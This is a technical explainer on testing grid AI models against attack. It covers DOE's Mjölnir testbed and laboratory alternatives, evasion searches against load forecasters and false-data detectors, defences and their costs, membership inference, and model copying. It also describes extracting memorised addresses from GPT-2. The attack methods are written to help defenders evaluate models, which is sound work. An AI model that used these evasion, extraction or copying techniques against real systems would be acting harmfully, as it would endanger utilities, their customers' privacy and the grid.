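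A company that only wants to buy a test might prefer a strategic partnership project, in which it pays the laboratory for defined work. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Partnering & Funding Mechanisms* explains that the sponsor can typically own the resulting data and mark it as proprietary, subject to some conditions. The fourth option is a user agreement, the contract for outsiders who use a DOE facility themselves. It has one version for work the user intends to publish and another for work that stays private.

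Of these, the private kind of user agreement looks closest to what DOE describes at Mjölnir, where users run the tests themselves. A CRADA would require a lot of paperwork for a few hours of testing, and would make more sense for a company that wanted to develop new attacks with Livermore's researchers.

### Other places to test

The main alternative to uploading a model is Dioptra, free software from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that anyone can download. A company installs it on its own computers and uses it to run attacks on a model and record the settings and results. The model and results can stay on site, but the company has to supply the computers and expertise.

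The other alternatives are projects at national laboratories, and several of them test something broader than a model on its own:

| | What it tests | Where the model stays | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mjölnir | An uploaded model under attack | On the testbed; DOE has not said whose machines | Energy companies, vendors and researchers, on unpublished terms |
| Dioptra | A model under attacks that the user sets up | On the user's own computers | Anyone |
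| AMARANTH, Idaho National Laboratory | The safety and resilience of AI for running the grid | Not stated; the test grid is in Idaho | Industry partners, by arrangement |
| Red-team work, National Laboratory of the Rockies | AI that detects and counters attacks on small power sources | In the laboratory's isolated test range | Project partners; others can propose work |
| STAISYS, Sandia National Laboratories | AI inside an emulated energy system under attack | Not stated | No outside access announced |
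| Center for AI Security Research, Oak Ridge National Laboratory | How AI models respond to attacks, at large scale | Not stated | Federal agencies are the named partners |

Idaho has the most realistic equipment, a power grid on the laboratory's site that can operate at up to 138 kilovolts. Researchers can connect an AI-enhanced controller to real equipment there and see the effects of a bad decision. AMARANTH grew out of a workshop with utilities, vendors and regulators, where vendors admitted they had no systematic way to assess the risks of the AI tools they were keen to sell (Huffman, 2025, *TAIGR*). The wider initiative, TAIGR, is voluntary and follows the model of CyTRICS, the programme that tests industrial control equipment. In August 2025 its working groups had not yet developed their test procedures, so a company asking now should check whether they have finished.

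The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, is working with Cornell Tech on a structured method for attacking AI models that protect groups of small power sources, such as solar installations, in a CESER-sponsored project. According to NLR's *Security of Artificial Intelligence*, the attackers work with the developers, who can use the findings to improve their algorithms. That is a good way to fix a model, though a buyer who wants an independent verdict might prefer testers less close to its developers. In *Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, NLR invites utilities and grid operators to work with it on developing and validating AI.

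STAISYS is one of four Sandia projects that CESER is funding through AI-FORTS. Its researchers plan to put AI into emulated energy systems, which imitate real ones in software, and attack them many times. Sandia National Laboratories' *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats* adds that they will estimate the damage from each kind of attack and the uncertainty in that estimate. The uncertainty is useful because a single successful attack shows that a failure is possible but not how often it would happen.

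Oak Ridge is aiming to assess models quickly. Edmon Begoli, who directs its centre, told GovCIO Media & Research (*DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure*) that people need months to assess a model, which is too slow for an agency that has to deploy it in one month. His team uses a tool called Lantern to study attacks and was preparing another, Photon, to evaluate large numbers of models. He named the Department of Homeland Security, the Air Force Research Laboratory and the military research agency DARPA as partners, so a utility is not an obvious customer.

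### A shared testbed or the company's own computers

A shared testbed is most useful when a buyer and a seller don't fully trust each other. A utility choosing between two forecasters has little reason to rely on each vendor's own tests, because the vendors choose the attacks. The vendors may refuse to give the utility their model files. If both vendors upload their models to Mjölnir, the utility could get white-box results for the two models under the same attacks without receiving either model. DOE has not said that the testbed supports this arrangement.

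A federal laboratory also has some credibility as an impartial evaluator. The Department of Energy calls its AI testbeds a "neutral platform" that can host sensitive data, and it has systems for open, controlled and classified information. One team at Livermore can maintain a set of attacks that hundreds of companies would otherwise each have to build, which especially helps small utilities.

Pooling puts many companies' models, and the attacks that defeat them, in one place, so an intruder who got in would learn more than from breaking into any single utility. Livermore has long experience of guarding secrets, but companies would still be right to ask how the testbed separates users from each other and whether it deletes models after a test.

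In-house testing avoids that exposure and the wait for an agreement. It is also easy to repeat, which matters because a company may retrain a forecaster every month and each new version can have new weaknesses. The company can use its real data and full threat model, including details it would withhold from an outsider. But staff who built a model may not attack it very hard, and an inexperienced team can easily conclude that a model is robust when the attack was weak.

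The two approaches work well together. A company can test in-house first, fix what it finds and upload only the version it intends to use. If the real model is too sensitive to upload, the company can train a stand-in of the same design on public data and upload that. Testing the stand-in would help compare designs, but it would not show how robust the real model is, because models of the same design can have different weaknesses if they were trained on different data.

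The utility with the example forecaster should test it in-house. The formula is simple enough to attack with a pocket calculator, and uploading it would give away information for little benefit. A vendor that sells one neural network to twenty utilities has much more to gain from Mjölnir, since it could use a single result from a neutral laboratory to answer the same question from all twenty customers. Before signing the purchase contract, those customers should ask for the right to see the full result, not just the vendor's summary.

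## Testing whether altered inputs can mislead a model

An evasion test measures how far an attacker could push a finished model's output by changing its inputs a little. The tester plays the attacker and works through four steps:

1. Fix the threat model: which inputs the attacker can reach, and what kind of error they want.
2. Set a perturbation bound for each of those inputs.
3. Search within the bounds for the change that does the most damage.
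4. Record the model's error on the untouched inputs (the clean error) and on the altered ones (the attacked error).

Researchers write the search as a maximisation problem. Xu and Teng (2023), in *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting*, give a version for forecasting electricity demand, which engineers call load. If each input has its own bound, the problem is:

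max L(f(x + δ), y), over all changes δ with |δᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every input i

Here x is the true inputs, δ is the attacker's changes to them, and εᵢ is the bound on the change to input i. The model is f, and y is the actual demand. The loss L measures how wrong the forecast is, and Xu and Teng use the squared error. The tester looks for the permitted change that makes the loss largest.

### The worst case for the example forecaster

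In the example forecaster's original threat model, the attacker could not alter yesterday's peak. Suppose the utility has since moved that figure to a vendor's cloud service, where an attacker could alter it by up to 1 per cent, or 9.6 MW, before anyone noticed. The attacker can still alter the temperature by up to 2 °C.

No search is needed here. The formula is linear, so a change to one input has the same effect whatever the other input is. The tester takes the size of each weight (the number that multiplies an input), multiplies it by that input's bound, and adds the results:

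Worst shift = 0.55 × 9.6 + 12 × 2 = 5.28 + 24 = 29.28 MW

In general, the worst shift is Σ|wᵢ|εᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight of input i and εᵢ is the most the attacker can change that input. The sum ignores the weights' signs because the attacker can choose the direction of each change. To lower this forecast, the attacker reduces both inputs, to 950.4 MW and 28 °C, and the forecast falls from 1,000 MW to 970.72 MW.

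If the forecast was already going to be 20 MW too low that day, which is the typical clean error, the shortfall is 49.28 MW. The utility holds 50 MW in reserve, so the model passes by only 0.72 MW. It would fail if both bounds were 2.5 per cent higher, or if the clean error were 21 MW.

The loss also has to match the direction of error in the threat model, and squared error ignores direction. If a forecast was going to be 20 MW too high, a search that maximises squared error would push it to 49.28 MW too high, while a search for the lowest forecast would leave it only 9.28 MW too low. If forecasts are equally often 20 MW too high and 20 MW too low, the average error under attack is 49.28 MW with the first search and 29.28 MW with the second, for the same model and the same bounds.

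Some researchers, including Xu and Teng, report how far an attack moves the forecast rather than how wrong the forecast becomes. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) does the same for attacks on the electricity price forecasts that industrial plants use to schedule production. This shift isolates the attack's effect, but a utility also needs the total error, because its reserve has to cover both that effect and the model's ordinary errors.

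### Why a neural network needs a search

In a neural network, the effect of changing one input can depend on the size of the change and on all the other inputs, so adding up weights no longer works. Suppose a network has learned that demand is lowest at 18 °C and rises by 12 MW for every degree above that, because of air conditioning, or below it, because of heating. The forecast temperature is 19 °C, and an attacker who wants a low demand forecast can change it by 2 °C.

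The method that needs the least computation is a one-step gradient search. The gradient is the slope of the model's output with respect to each input. At 19 °C the slope for temperature is positive, meaning that a slightly lower temperature lowers the forecast, so the search takes the largest step allowed, down to 17 °C. At that temperature, heating demand cancels the saving from air conditioning and the forecast is the same as at 19 °C, so the tester would record a shift of zero.

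A repeated gradient search takes small steps and recalculates the slope after each one. In this example it would stop at 18 °C, where it would find the true worst case, a shift of 12 MW. It takes perhaps a hundred times as much computing as a single step, but that is still a small amount for most forecasters. A complicated network may have several low points, and the search can get stuck in a shallow one. Testers reduce that risk by repeating the search from different starting points within the bounds.

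A query-only search tries a change to the input, checks the new forecast, and keeps the change if the forecast moved in the intended direction. It usually takes many more model runs than a gradient-based search, and it may miss the worst case if the number of queries is limited. But it works on a product that the tester can reach only through a login. The threat is also realistic because, as *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) points out, attackers can query forecasting services in the cloud without breaking into a utility's network.

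For small networks built from straight-line pieces, a common type, a tester can find the exact worst case. Xu and Teng did this by converting the search into an optimisation problem that standard software can solve exactly. Their forecaster had layers of only 40, 20, 10 and 1 units. The method becomes slow as networks grow, so testers of large models generally have to accept a search that may miss the worst case.

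Adding random noise to the inputs is a much weaker test than any of these searches, although it may look similar in a report. If an attacker can move a linear model's forecast by up to 1 MW through each of 100 inputs, the worst case is a 100 MW error. Random changes within the same bounds mostly cancel out, and typically move the forecast by about 6 MW.

### Attacks on load forecasters

Researchers were attacking load-forecasting models by 2019. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019) concerns models that, much like the invented one, take past demand and weather forecasts as inputs.

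Other forecasters use readings from customers' meters, which an attacker could alter too. Zhou, Li and colleagues, in *Evaluating Resilience of Grid Load Predictions under Stealthy Adversarial Attacks*, simulated a local distribution network with 109 homes and businesses in 2019. They limited how many meters the attacker could alter and set the bound on each as a percentage of its reading, since a small change for a factory would be a large one for a flat. They also added an anomaly detector, a second model that flags meters with unusual readings, and assumed that the attacker knew how it worked. They argue that a single gradient step falls short in this setting because the forecaster isn't linear and the detector can catch the meters that change most. They therefore used a repeated search that checked its changes against the detector as it went along.

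A year later, *Online Testbed for Evaluating Vulnerability* (2020) described TeSER, a testbed for such experiments. It combined a tool for designing neural networks, a simulator of distribution grids and a web-based workspace, so that users could build a load forecaster and attack it in one place. TeSER had a similar purpose to the later Mjölnir, but it was a small academic project limited to one kind of model.

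Many newer forecasting models come already trained on large collections of time series, or adapt a language model to predict numbers. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) developed an attack on these models that requires no gradients or knowledge of the model's internals.

In November 2026, Shi, Sun and colleagues tested a defence for energy forecasting against that attack and a second one, which used a generator of realistic-looking anomalies (*Detect, Repair and Audit*). They used three sets of hourly electricity data, covering regional demand in the eastern United States, national figures from Romania, and the consumption of individual customers. The defence first checks whether a 256-hour stretch of data has been altered. If so, it tries to repair the data before the forecaster uses it.

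The researchers scored detection by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector catches most attacks and raises few false alarms. The best version of their detector scored between 0.92 and 1.00 on every combination of dataset and attack. When they built the same detector around a different forecasting model, the scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.99. The anomaly detector built into TimeGPT, a commercial forecaster, never scored above 0.32. A utility that buys a forecaster with built-in anomaly detection should therefore test that feature before relying on it.

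The high scores warrant some caution because the changes to the data were very large. Shi and colleagues do not state a perturbation bound, but they report how far the altered data were from the originals, on a scale where replacing every reading with the average for that stretch would score 1. On the American and Romanian data, the altered inputs scored between 2.4 and 11.5, so they were further from the originals than a flat line would have been. Even after repair, they scored between 1.6 and 1.9. Catching changes of that size is useful, but it is weak evidence that the detector would catch an attacker who shifted the temperature by 2 °C.

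They also assumed that the attacker knows the defence exists and how it works in general, but they did not tune either attack to get past it. Seven years earlier, Zhou and colleagues had given their attacker the harder task of getting past a defence.

### Attacks on false-data detectors

Grid operators estimate the state of their network from thousands of measurements, and their software discards readings that are inconsistent with the rest. An attacker who knows the network well enough can change several readings together so that they remain consistent. Engineers call this a stealthy false data injection attack, and many research groups have trained detectors to catch it. An evasion test measures whether an attacker can also avoid detection by one of these detectors.

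Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, ran one of the more careful tests, also in November 2026. Their detector was a random forest, which takes a vote among 300 decision trees. It sorted half-second windows of network traffic and grid measurements into normal operation and five kinds of attack. Its clean F1, averaged over the six classes, was 0.96. They then let attackers change each grid measurement by up to a tenth of its standard deviation, a measure of how much it normally varies:

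| Search | F1 of the original detector | F1 after training on attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Gradient search on a stand-in model | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Adaptive search on the detector itself | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Adaptive search that also changes the network-traffic inputs | 0.34 | 0.55 |

A tester who ran only the random and gradient searches would have overestimated the detector's resistance to altered inputs, even though the two results agreed. Decision trees have no useful gradient, so Hoque and colleagues ran the gradient search on a neural network that imitated the forest, then tried the resulting inputs on the real detector. These inputs did no better than random guessing.

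The clean score of 0.96 also overstated the detector's performance, because Hoque and colleagues shuffled the windows before dividing them into training and test data, which put near-copies of some test windows into the training set. When they trained the detector only on earlier windows and tested it on later ones, the average fell to 0.88. Anyone recording a clean error for a forecaster or a detector should likewise use data from after the training period, because the model will work on such data in practice.

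### Inputs that could not occur

Many attack methods come from image recognition, where a program can change any pixel without breaking a law of physics. But in a grid, the power flowing into a substation has to match the power flowing out, apart from losses, and ordinary checking software will flag a changed reading that breaks this balance. Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025) point out in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* that an attacker on the grid has to get past this software as well as any AI detector.

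Ignoring physics can distort a test's result in either direction. If the test leaves out the utility's ordinary checks, physically impossible inputs make the model look more fragile than it is in use. Hoque and colleagues say that the attacks in the table above use such inputs. They say these attacks show how badly a model could perform within the bound, but that an attacker on a real grid could not carry them out as they stand.

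If the test includes the checks, they reject the crude attacks and the system looks safer than it is. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) compares an attack designed to obey physical laws with others, including a plain repeated gradient search. Against whichever detector was hardest to fool in each run, the gradient search escaped detection 4.2 per cent of the time and the physics-aware attack 72.7 per cent. Averaging across attacks hid the strongest detector's weakness, since it missed only 10.8 per cent of all attacks but 73.8 per cent of the physics-aware ones.

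An attacker limited to possible inputs can still mislead a model. In a separate experiment on a simulated grid with 14 connection points, Hoque and colleagues allowed only changes consistent with a simplified model of power flow, and the detector's F1 fell from 0.97 to 0.33.

The example forecaster has only two inputs, but any altered values should still be plausible together. Demand is usually high on a hot day, so a false temperature of 28 °C alongside a peak of 950 MW is believable. It would be less believable if other weather stations nearby were all reporting 30 °C. Testing a forecaster that takes 24 hourly temperatures requires a further rule, because a search that treats each hour separately may produce temperatures that jump up and down by 4 °C every hour, which a meteorologist would spot at once. The tester can limit the change from one hour to the next, or allow the attacker only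 a smooth shift of the whole day's temperatures.

### Bounds chosen for convenience

Testing software often rescales every input to run from 0 to 1 and then applies the same bound to all of them. This is convenient, but the bound can allow very different real-world changes for different inputs. If temperatures in the training data run from −10 °C to 40 °C, a bound of 0.1 lets the attacker change the temperature by 5 °C. The same bound lets the attacker change the wind direction by 36 degrees. Applying it to the date makes no sense, because the utility knows what day it is. Xu and Teng do not let the attacker change the date or time, and they regard bounds above 0.2 on the other inputs as unrealistic.

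The bound also affects comparisons between attacks. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) tested an AI controller that earns a numerical reward for keeping voltages within limits on a simulated network with 20 solar installations. A one-step gradient attack cut the controller's average reward by 228 per cent, and a repeated gradient attack cut it by 181 per cent. The repeated attack made changes less than half as large, so the bigger drop in reward doesn't mean that the one-step attack is stronger.

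Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, let the attacker make any change that does not trigger the forecaster's alarm, rather than setting a fixed bound. They reason that real attackers keep their changes small only to avoid being caught. The example's 2 °C limit rests on similar reasoning, since it comes from the difference at which staff investigate. This kind of test works only if its alarm is the one the utility uses. If the alarm exists only on paper, or staff have learned to ignore it, an attacker can make much larger changes than the test assumes.

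Testing at several bounds is better than testing at one. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025) does this for six pre-trained forecasting models, and also varies the position of the attack, the length of the input and the size of the model. For a utility, the most useful figure is probably the smallest bound at which the model fails. If only the temperature is open to attack, the example forecaster fails once the attacker can change it by more than 2.5 °C, since 12 MW per °C × 2.5 °C equals the 30 MW margin. Operators can compare that limit with the errors they see in their weather feed.

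### Weak searches

A search that misses the worst input can make a fragile model look strong, and the result won't show that the search failed. One of Anand and Pappas's forecasters predicted the daily number of births in the United States with an average error of 379.1. A gradient search with small steps raised the error to 379.5, which on its own would suggest that the model was very robust. They then used an attack that needs no access to the model and scales the input data up or down as far as the alarm allows, which raised the error to 922.4.

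The gap was smaller on electricity data, where the simple attack did about as much damage as gradient searches with small and moderate steps. An attacker who knows less about the model should not be able to do more damage than one who knows everything about it, so when that happens in a test, the better-informed search has failed.

A tester can look for other signs of a weak search. More steps or more queries should never reduce the damage, and if the damage is still growing at the end, the search stopped too early. An attack with very wide bounds should break almost any model. If the forecast barely moves when the attacker can change the temperature by 30 °C, the search is probably broken, or the model does not use the weather data.

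The example forecaster can be used to check the software. Its worst shift is exactly 29.28 MW, so any search method given the formula and the two bounds should return that number. A method that returns 25 MW on this two-input problem will not do well on a neural network with 200 inputs.

DOE has not said which search methods Mjölnir uses or how long they run. A user who gets a good result from Mjölnir should ask for both details, and for the result of at least one search of a different type.

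### Defences and what they cost

The most common defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training so that it learns to answer correctly anyway. This usually makes the model less sensitive to its inputs, which can reduce its accuracy when there is no attack. Xu and Teng measured this effect for an attacker who blocks inputs, forcing the forecaster to fill the gaps with zeros or averages. Training against this attack generally cut the resulting shifts in the forecast by more than half. It also raised the error without an attack from 6.07 per cent to between 6.88 and 6.95 per cent, depending on how the forecaster filled the gaps.

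The rise of less than one percentage point is about a seventh of the original error. If the example forecaster's clean error grew by the same proportion, it would rise from 20 MW to about 23 MW. If the training also halved the worst shift, to 14.64 MW, the shortfall under attack would drop from 49.28 MW to about 37.5 MW. The utility would be accepting about 3 MW of extra error every day to reduce the shortfall by nearly 12 MW if an attack ever happened. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely an attack is and how much a shortage would cost.

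Training a model against attacks doesn't always raise its error on clean data that much. Anand and Pappas trained a forecaster this way for a single large electricity customer, and its clean error fell slightly, from 48.18 to 46.36 kilowatts. They attribute this to the model fitting the quirks of its training data less closely. They did not report how the forecaster performed under attack without this training, so the benefit is hard to judge. On three other datasets, where they gave both figures, the error under attack fell by 3 to 16 per cent.

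Another method, randomised smoothing, runs the model on many copies of the input, each with different random noise, and takes the majority answer. In tests by Hoque and colleagues, it raised the detector's F1 under the adaptive attack from 0.67 to 0.80, but 9.1 per cent of normal windows then set off a false alarm. At two windows a second, that would be about eleven false alarms a minute, too many for a control room to tolerate.

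Defenders can also keep changing the system an attacker is trying to fool. Chen and colleagues replaced a single false-data detector with a pool of neural networks that they regularly update. An attack built to fool one network often fails against the others. The pool detected these attacks with up to 94.2 per cent accuracy. Accuracy rose above 99 per cent when they also made small changes to the electrical properties of some transmission lines, so that the attacker's knowledge of the grid went out of date. Changing the lines requires special equipment and makes the grid slightly more expensive to run.

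| Defence | Result under attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training of a load forecaster (Xu and Teng) | Shifts from blocked inputs generally fall by more than half | Clean error rises from 6.07% to 6.88–6.95% |
| Adversarial training of a false-data detector, with physically possible attacks (Hoque and colleagues) | Share of attacks caught rises from 26% to 53% | Clean F1 falls from 0.89 to 0.84 |
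| Randomised smoothing of a detector (Hoque and colleagues) | F1 rises from 0.67 to 0.80 | False alarms on 9.1% of normal windows |
| Detection and repair of altered data (Shi and colleagues) | Distortion of the inputs falls by 35–83% | False alarms on 2.2% of clean data; 2.1% of repairs make the forecast worse |
| Changing pool of detectors (Chen and colleagues) | Up to 94.2% accuracy | Several networks to train and keep up to date |

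The table's figures for repair are for ordinary conditions. Shi and colleagues found that repair does worst when there are no similar past periods to compare with the suspicious data. During rare events, the system attempted a repair in only 55 per cent of the cases it flagged, and 9.7 per cent of its repairs made the forecast worse. A record heatwave is a rare event, and it is also when the utility in the example most needs an accurate forecast.

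Checks outside the model can have fewer drawbacks than changing the model. If the example utility's staff investigated temperature differences above 1 °C rather than 2 °C, the worst shift would fall by 12 MW, to 17.28 MW, with no loss of accuracy. Staff would spend more time investigating, because unaltered weather forecasts often differ by a degree.

Attackers can also evade a check by introducing false values slowly. Hoque and colleagues tested an alarm that compares each new estimate of the grid's state with a prediction from recent ones. It caught every fast attack but only 10 per cent of the slowest ones, because the prediction gradually adjusted to the false data. A different alarm, which looks for states unlike the grid's normal patterns, caught all the slow attacks on a small simulated grid, but 48 per cent of the slowest ones on a larger grid with 118 connection points.

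Any new defence changes the threat model, so the utility has to repeat the evasion test with an attacker who knows about the defence. For the forecaster with the tighter temperature check, the new test should limit temperature changes to 1 °C and also check whether altering yesterday's peak can mislead the model, since the attacker now has more reason to try it.

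## Testing for leaked data and hidden tampering

A model that passes an evasion test can still give away its training data, and someone may have tampered with it before the utility received it. Testing for these problems often takes more than the model file:

| Test | Question | What the tester needs besides the model |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Was this record in the training data? | Some records from the training data and similar ones from outside it |
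| Reconstruction | Can an attacker recover a training record, or part of one? | The true records, to check the guesses |
| Model copying | How closely can an attacker imitate the model by querying it? | Realistic inputs |
| Poisoning | How much damage does altered training data do? | The training data, code and settings |
| Backdoor search | Does a hidden trigger change the output? | Clean inputs and, ideally, the training data |
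| Sensor failure | What happens when an input is missing or stuck? | Past inputs and the software that fills gaps |

DOE has not said which of these tests Mjölnir runs. Its promises about exposed data and about failures or compromises could cover all six tests or only two or three. If users upload only the model, the testbed cannot run a full poisoning test.

### Membership inference

Most models are slightly more accurate on the records they were trained on, and a membership inference test measures this difference. Suppose a model that forecasts individual households' electricity use is usually off by 0.5 kilowatts (kW) for a household outside its training data. If it is off by only 0.1 kW for one household, that household may well have been in the training data.

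Testers who use only this rule make many mistakes, because some households are easy to predict. Any model might have a small error for a retired couple with the same routine every day. Testers therefore train reference models, often called shadow models, on similar data with and without the couple's readings. If the models trained without those readings are also off by 0.1 kW, the small error is no evidence that the tested model was trained on them. *A new membership inference attack that spots memorization* (2025) uses a reference model in this way for both predictive and generative models.

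*Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) divides existing methods into two groups. Statistical methods calculate a measure from the outputs of the target and shadow models, and the best ones adjust the threshold to each record's difficulty. Statistical methods often fail when the outputs for members and outsiders are too similar. The other methods train a classifier to tell members from outsiders, in some cases by imitating the target's training at several stages.

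Strong tests can take a lot of computing, because the leading methods train hundreds of shadow models, according to *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The paper's own method trains a small number of models that closely imitate the target, and needs less than 5 per cent of the computing. A utility has enough computing power to train hundreds of copies of a forecaster that trains in two minutes, but not of a large pre-trained model. If the tester reduces the computing by using a single error threshold, a good result is weak evidence that the model would resist a better-equipped attacker.

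The outsiders also have to resemble the members. If the members' readings come from 2024 and the outsiders' from 2025, the test may detect a difference in weather, such as a hotter summer, instead of membership. The tester should decide whether to look for single records or whole customers, because an attacker who has a year of someone's daily readings can combine weak evidence from each of the 365 readings into much stronger evidence.

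### How much a flag reveals

Suppose a utility trains a household forecasting model on data from 500 customers and leaves out 500 similar customers. A membership test, which tries to identify the customers in the training data, flags 150 of those who were included and 50 of those who were left out. The test has found 30 per cent of the customers in the training data with a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, and 75 per cent of its 200 flags are correct.

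The 75 per cent figure depends on the utility's choice to make half the candidates members. An attacker might have a list of 1,000 households, of which 100 were in the training data. At the same rates, the test would flag 30 members and 90 outsiders, so 25 per cent of its flags would be right. On a list of 100,000 households with 500 members, it would flag 150 members and 9,950 outsiders, and about 1.5 per cent of its flags would be right.

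The model leaks the same amount in all three cases. The test flags members three times as often as outsiders, so a flag triples the odds that a candidate is a member. Odds of 1 to 1 become 3 to 1, and odds of 1 to 9 become 3 to 9. A utility that receives a membership score should therefore ask how often the test flags members and how often it flags outsiders. The share of correct flags is hard to interpret unless the tester also reports how many candidates were members.

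Attackers can also choose to act only on the guesses they are most sure of. Suppose a stricter threshold flags 20 members and one outsider. The test finds only 4 per cent of the members, but each flag multiplies the odds of membership by 20, and about 69 per cent of the flags on the list with 100 members would be right. A model can therefore look fairly safe on average and still expose a few customers badly. The figure of 20 is uncertain because it rests on a single false alarm. With three false alarms it would fall below 7, so measuring this kind of leak takes many more outsiders.

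The harm depends on what membership in the training data reveals. If the utility trained the model on all its customers, membership shows only that a household buys electricity from it. If it used only customers who had registered medical equipment at home, or whom it suspected of tampering with their meters, membership reveals the equipment or the suspicion. In that case, even flags that are right 25 per cent of the time could do harm, including to the 90 households wrongly flagged.

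### Recovering readings and grid details

Reconstruction recovers the data itself. The simplest example is a model that reports only the average evening peak of a group of homes. For 20 homes the average is 2.0 kW. Another home joins, the utility retrains the model, and the average rises to 2.1 kW. Anyone who has seen both figures can work out the newcomer's peak:

21 × 2.1 − 20 × 2.0 = 4.1 kW

Recovering data from most models is much harder than recovering it from an average, but successive versions of a model can leak data in a similar way. If outsiders have had access to an older version, the test should include that version.

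In *Learning Defensive Policies against Diverse Inference Attacks for Smart Meter Privacy*, Zhang and Mustafa (2026) explain that software can use detailed readings of a home's total consumption to work out the use of individual appliances and recover sensitive patterns of behaviour. A burglar could use these patterns to tell when the house is empty.

Models that fill gaps in meter data can also leak the data they were trained on. An attacker who knows a household's morning readings can ask the model to fill in the evening ones. If its answers are much closer to the truth than a reference model's, it has probably memorised that household's data. *Uncovering Memorization in Timeseries Imputation models* (2026) links membership inference to this kind of leak. The paper cites a public set of meter readings from London households, which testers could use to train reference models.

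Attackers can also generate many plausible records and keep those that a membership test flags, as Wang and Luan (2026) describe in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*. In *Complete Evaluation on Advanced Reactor Machine Learning Subversion Attacks* (2023), Spirito, Kerby and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory tried this method on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They gave it the beginning of a type of web address common in academic publishing and had it complete the address 12,000 times. After removing duplicates, they ranked the results using the model's confidence and a measure that penalises repetitive text. Of the top 50 addresses, 42 worked.

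The team treated a working address as a sign that GPT-2 had memorised it. That is reasonable but not conclusive, since the addresses led to figures and tables in articles and the model may have guessed some from the numbering. The team also reported that lower-ranked addresses worked less often but did not measure how much less, so the 42 successes are not enough to calculate a false-alarm rate.

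A grid model may leak sensitive information that isn't in any single record. Someone who can query a fault locator could change the voltage and current readings slightly and use the answers to estimate a line's length or electrical properties. Vassilev and colleagues also list property inference, in which the attacker learns something about the training data as a whole, such as the share of homes in a district that charge electric cars.

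### Copying a model

Three queries were enough to copy the example forecaster exactly. Two projects at Idaho National Laboratory tried to copy more complicated models. They called this an "inference attack", a term easily confused with membership inference. *Autonomous System Subversion Tactics* (Spirito, Gomez and colleagues, 2022) describes the earlier project, in which undergraduates did most of the technical work. Several of its models were trained on data from nuclear reactor simulators and distinguished normal operation from events such as a failed coolant pump.

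The attacker in these experiments had a set of inputs and the model's answers to them. Software that automatically tries many kinds of model then looked for one that gave the same answers:

| Original model | What the attacker had | How well the copy matched |
|---|---|---|
| Group of decision trees, reactor data (2022) | 55,000 inputs and answers, half of them for training | At least 98% of answers |
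| Simple two-way classifier, reactor data (2022) | 625 inputs and answers | Nearly all answers |
| Neural network, handwritten digits (2022) | The original's test images and answers | 96% of answers |
| Neural network that continues a wave (2022) | 1,000 artificial waves and answers | Fairly well for one point ahead, poorly for ten |
| Four image classifiers (2023) | 7,000 to 21,600 images and answers | 78–97% of answers on images new to the copy |

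The copies of the simple classifier took less than four minutes each on average. In the 2023 work, Spirito and colleagues needed about six lines of code to produce and save a copy.

The wave experiment is the closest to demand forecasting, and it was the least successful, though this may be due more to the software than to the difficulty of copying forecasters. The students thought an attacker might have to design such a network by hand. Attackers also need realistic inputs. Data from nuclear plants is hard to obtain, whereas anyone can download past weather and regional electricity demand, so in this respect a load forecaster is an easier target.

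A copy of a model lets an attacker prepare other attacks in private. In 2022, Spirito and colleagues altered 12 samples of reactor data to mislead one neural network, then tested them on a different kind of model. Seven of the 12 misled that model too, although only two produced the intended wrong answer. The first network was not a copy of the second, so an attacker with a good copy might succeed more often.

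### Limiting leaks

Rounding a model's answers makes copying harder in some cases, but it would not protect the example forecaster. If the utility rounded the forecast to the nearest 10 MW, the attacker could raise the temperature by 10 °C instead of one. The forecast would rise from 1,000 MW to 1,120 MW, and the attacker could still work out that each degree adds 12 MW. Limiting queries works better for protecting models that take thousands of queries to copy. In 2022, Spirito and colleagues recommended protecting the data above all, because an attacker needs both realistic inputs and the model's answers to make a copy.

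Householders can hide some of what their meter readings reveal before any model uses them. Zhang and Mustafa propose charging and discharging a home battery so that the meter records misleading signs of appliance use. The method requires a battery in each home, but the readings remain accurate for forecasting because the battery changes how much power the home actually draws from the grid.

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect the trained model. Let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ in only one customer. A training method M has ε-differential privacy if, for every set S of possible models:

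P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 0, including the customer's data would not change the probability of any training outcome, so the model could learn nothing from anyone. To train a neural network this way, developers usually limit how much each record can change the model and add random noise at every training step. This version normally allows the probability to exceed the formula's limit by a small amount.

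By the same limit, no membership test can flag members more than e^ε times as often as outsiders. At ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so a test with a 10 per cent false-alarm rate can find at most 16.5 per cent of members. The test in the invented case found 30 per cent, three times its false-alarm rate, which implies an ε of at least 1.1, ignoring sampling error. A large enough test can therefore disprove a vendor's claim that its model has an ε of 0.5, but it cannot prove the claim, because a better attack might find more members.

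The loss of accuracy depends heavily on how many customers the data covers. Suppose the utility publishes the average evening peak of 20 homes and counts any peak above 10 kW as 10 kW. One home can then change the average by at most 10/20 = 0.5 kW. The standard method adds noise with a typical size of 0.5/ε, which is 0.5 kW at ε = 1, a quarter of the 2.0 kW average. With 500 homes, the typical noise would be 0.02 kW, or 1 per cent of the average.

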